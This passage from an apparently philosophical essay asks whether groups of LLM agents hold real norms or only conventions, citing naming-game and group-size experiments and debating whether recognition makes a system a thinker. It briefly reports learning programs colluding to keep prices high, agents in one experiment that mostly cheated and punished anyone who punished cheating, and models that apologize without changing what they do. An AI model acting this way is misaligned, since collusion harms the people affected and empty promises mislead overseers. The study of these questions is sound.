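| 24 agents settle on a name | Yes | Yes | Yes, but some names are favored | Yes |
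| A very large group settles on one of two words | Yes | Yes | No | No |

In the experiment with the simulated group, the other participants were only lines of text in the prompt, so they could not respond to anything the model did. Anagnou and Salge think the model learned to conform from text by people whose communities rewarded conformity. It reproduced that pattern even though no community was there to maintain it.

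The last row of the table is based on *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), which found that larger groups were more predictable. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. With the model Llama, this was true even for pairs of agents choosing between "short" and "tall". With Qwen, groups choosing between "Black" and "White" remained unpredictable up to about 10,000 agents. The researchers simulated the large groups using choice probabilities they had measured once, rather than running thousands of copies of a model.

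Even when groups pass all three tests, the agents' stake comes from the experimenters, who told them to collect points. Anagnou and Salge therefore argue that the naming game shows that models can sustain a norm, but not which norms they would form if nobody told them what to care about.

### From a convention to a standard

A group can have a norm in this sense without having any thoughts. Anagnou and Salge describe simple learning programs that set prices in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices high and to punish any program that undercut the others by starting a temporary price war. Over 1,000 runs, they settled on different prices. These programs seem to meet the definition, but few people would say they have beliefs about what a product ought to cost. The definition is about behavior, so this example doesn't undermine it, but passing the three tests is not enough to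 satisfy the shared-norm condition.

The letters in the naming game do not stand for anything, so an agent that chooses Q when its group has settled on M loses points but has not made a false statement. The agents also chose their letters by predicting what a player would do next, and such a prediction is not yet a judgment about what others ought to say.

Ashery and colleagues later added agents that always used a rival name. Once there were enough of these agents, the whole group switched to the rival name, and it took more of them to replace a favored name than an unfavored one. Names can reasonably change this way because a name is right if the group uses it. The same process would be a bad way to decide whether a mushroom is poisonous, since everyone in the group could be wrong.

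Researchers could test whether models have a shared standard as well as a convention by giving them a question they can get wrong. Suppose a group of agents has invented the word "tolk" for a stone that weighs more than a kilogram, and has sorted hundreds of stones with the same scale. In one version, a minority keeps insisting, without giving a reason, that some of the stones the group calls tolks are not tolks. In the other, a single agent tests the scale with a known weight and reports that the scale reads 200 grams too high.

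A group with only a convention would probably respond to how many agents disagreed. A group with a standard would resist the stubborn minority but listen to the single agent. It would then reclassify every stone that the scale had shown as weighing between 1 and 1.2 kilograms, including stones nobody had mentioned, and would treat the old labels as mistakes rather than as an earlier use of the word. The researchers should look at how the agents sort the stones, because models may apologize and promise to change without doing anything differently, as Anagnou and Salge warn.

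To share standards of correctness, agents would need to be able to challenge a punishment by giving a reason, as well as punish one another for using the wrong label. Punishment alone can enforce almost any pattern, including a bad one. In an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues that Anagnou and Salge discuss, agents could punish cheats and those who failed to punish cheats. When the instructions made the agents very bold and vengeful, nearly all of them cheated in two of the ten runs, and they punished anyone who punished cheating.

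Twenty-four copies of one model also may not be a community at all. Wittgenstein joked about someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its reports are true. Copies of a model can have different experiences, but they have the same weights and so may make the same mistakes. Models from different developers would provide a better check, though many would have learned from much of the same text.

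*Asymmetric Communication* would deny that even a successful group of stone sorters had norms of its own, because it counts patterns among models as norms only if people later take them up. But a remote village has norms before any anthropologist writes about them, because the villagers hold one another to them. If models did the same, the lack of a human reader would not be a good reason to treat them differently.

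### Whether recognition creates a thinker

A driving license, like a judge's office, is a status that someone has to grant. But driving examiners are testing an ability, and they make a mistake if they pass someone who cannot brake. Philosophers who think recognition makes someone answerable treat recognition like issuing the license, while their opponents treat it more like the examiners' judgment about whether the person can drive.

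ELIZA is a problem for the claim that recognition is enough. Even if thousands of people had sincerely treated it as answerable for what it said, it could not have noticed a contradiction or withdrawn a claim for a good reason, so it seems better to say that they would have been wrong. If people can be wrong to recognize something, whether they are right must depend on a fact about the thing itself. Brandom can accept this, because he distinguishes what a speaker is committed to from what others treat the speaker as committed to. But he then has to explain why recognizing ELIZA would be a mistake, and the obvious explanation is that it lacks these abilities.

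People can also fail to recognize someone they should. Courts have at various times refused to hear testimony from enslaved people, who could still think. A defender of recognition can answer that enslaved people recognized one another. They did, but presumably because they could tell that the others understood and could answer for what they said.

Two towns could have identical copies of a model that can check its claims, correct them and explain why. In one town, people treat the model as answerable for what it says, both in law and by custom, while in the other they treat it as an instrument. Both copies read the same timetable and tell a traveler that the last ferry leaves at eight. If recognition makes something a thinker, only the first copy thinks this, and the second could start to think it as soon as the town council passed a new law. Burge's patient doesn't support this view of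 recognition. What he believes depends partly on how other people use the word "arthritis", but their usage affects *which* belief he has, not whether he has any beliefs at all.

Recognition is much more plausible as an account of duties than of thinking. Whether a company or a chatbot has to pay Rosa's hotel bill depends on what people have agreed, and a change in the law could change the answer. Recognition may also help people become thinkers, since adults treat children as answerable before they really are. But a system that acquired the ability to think in some other way would not need recognition.
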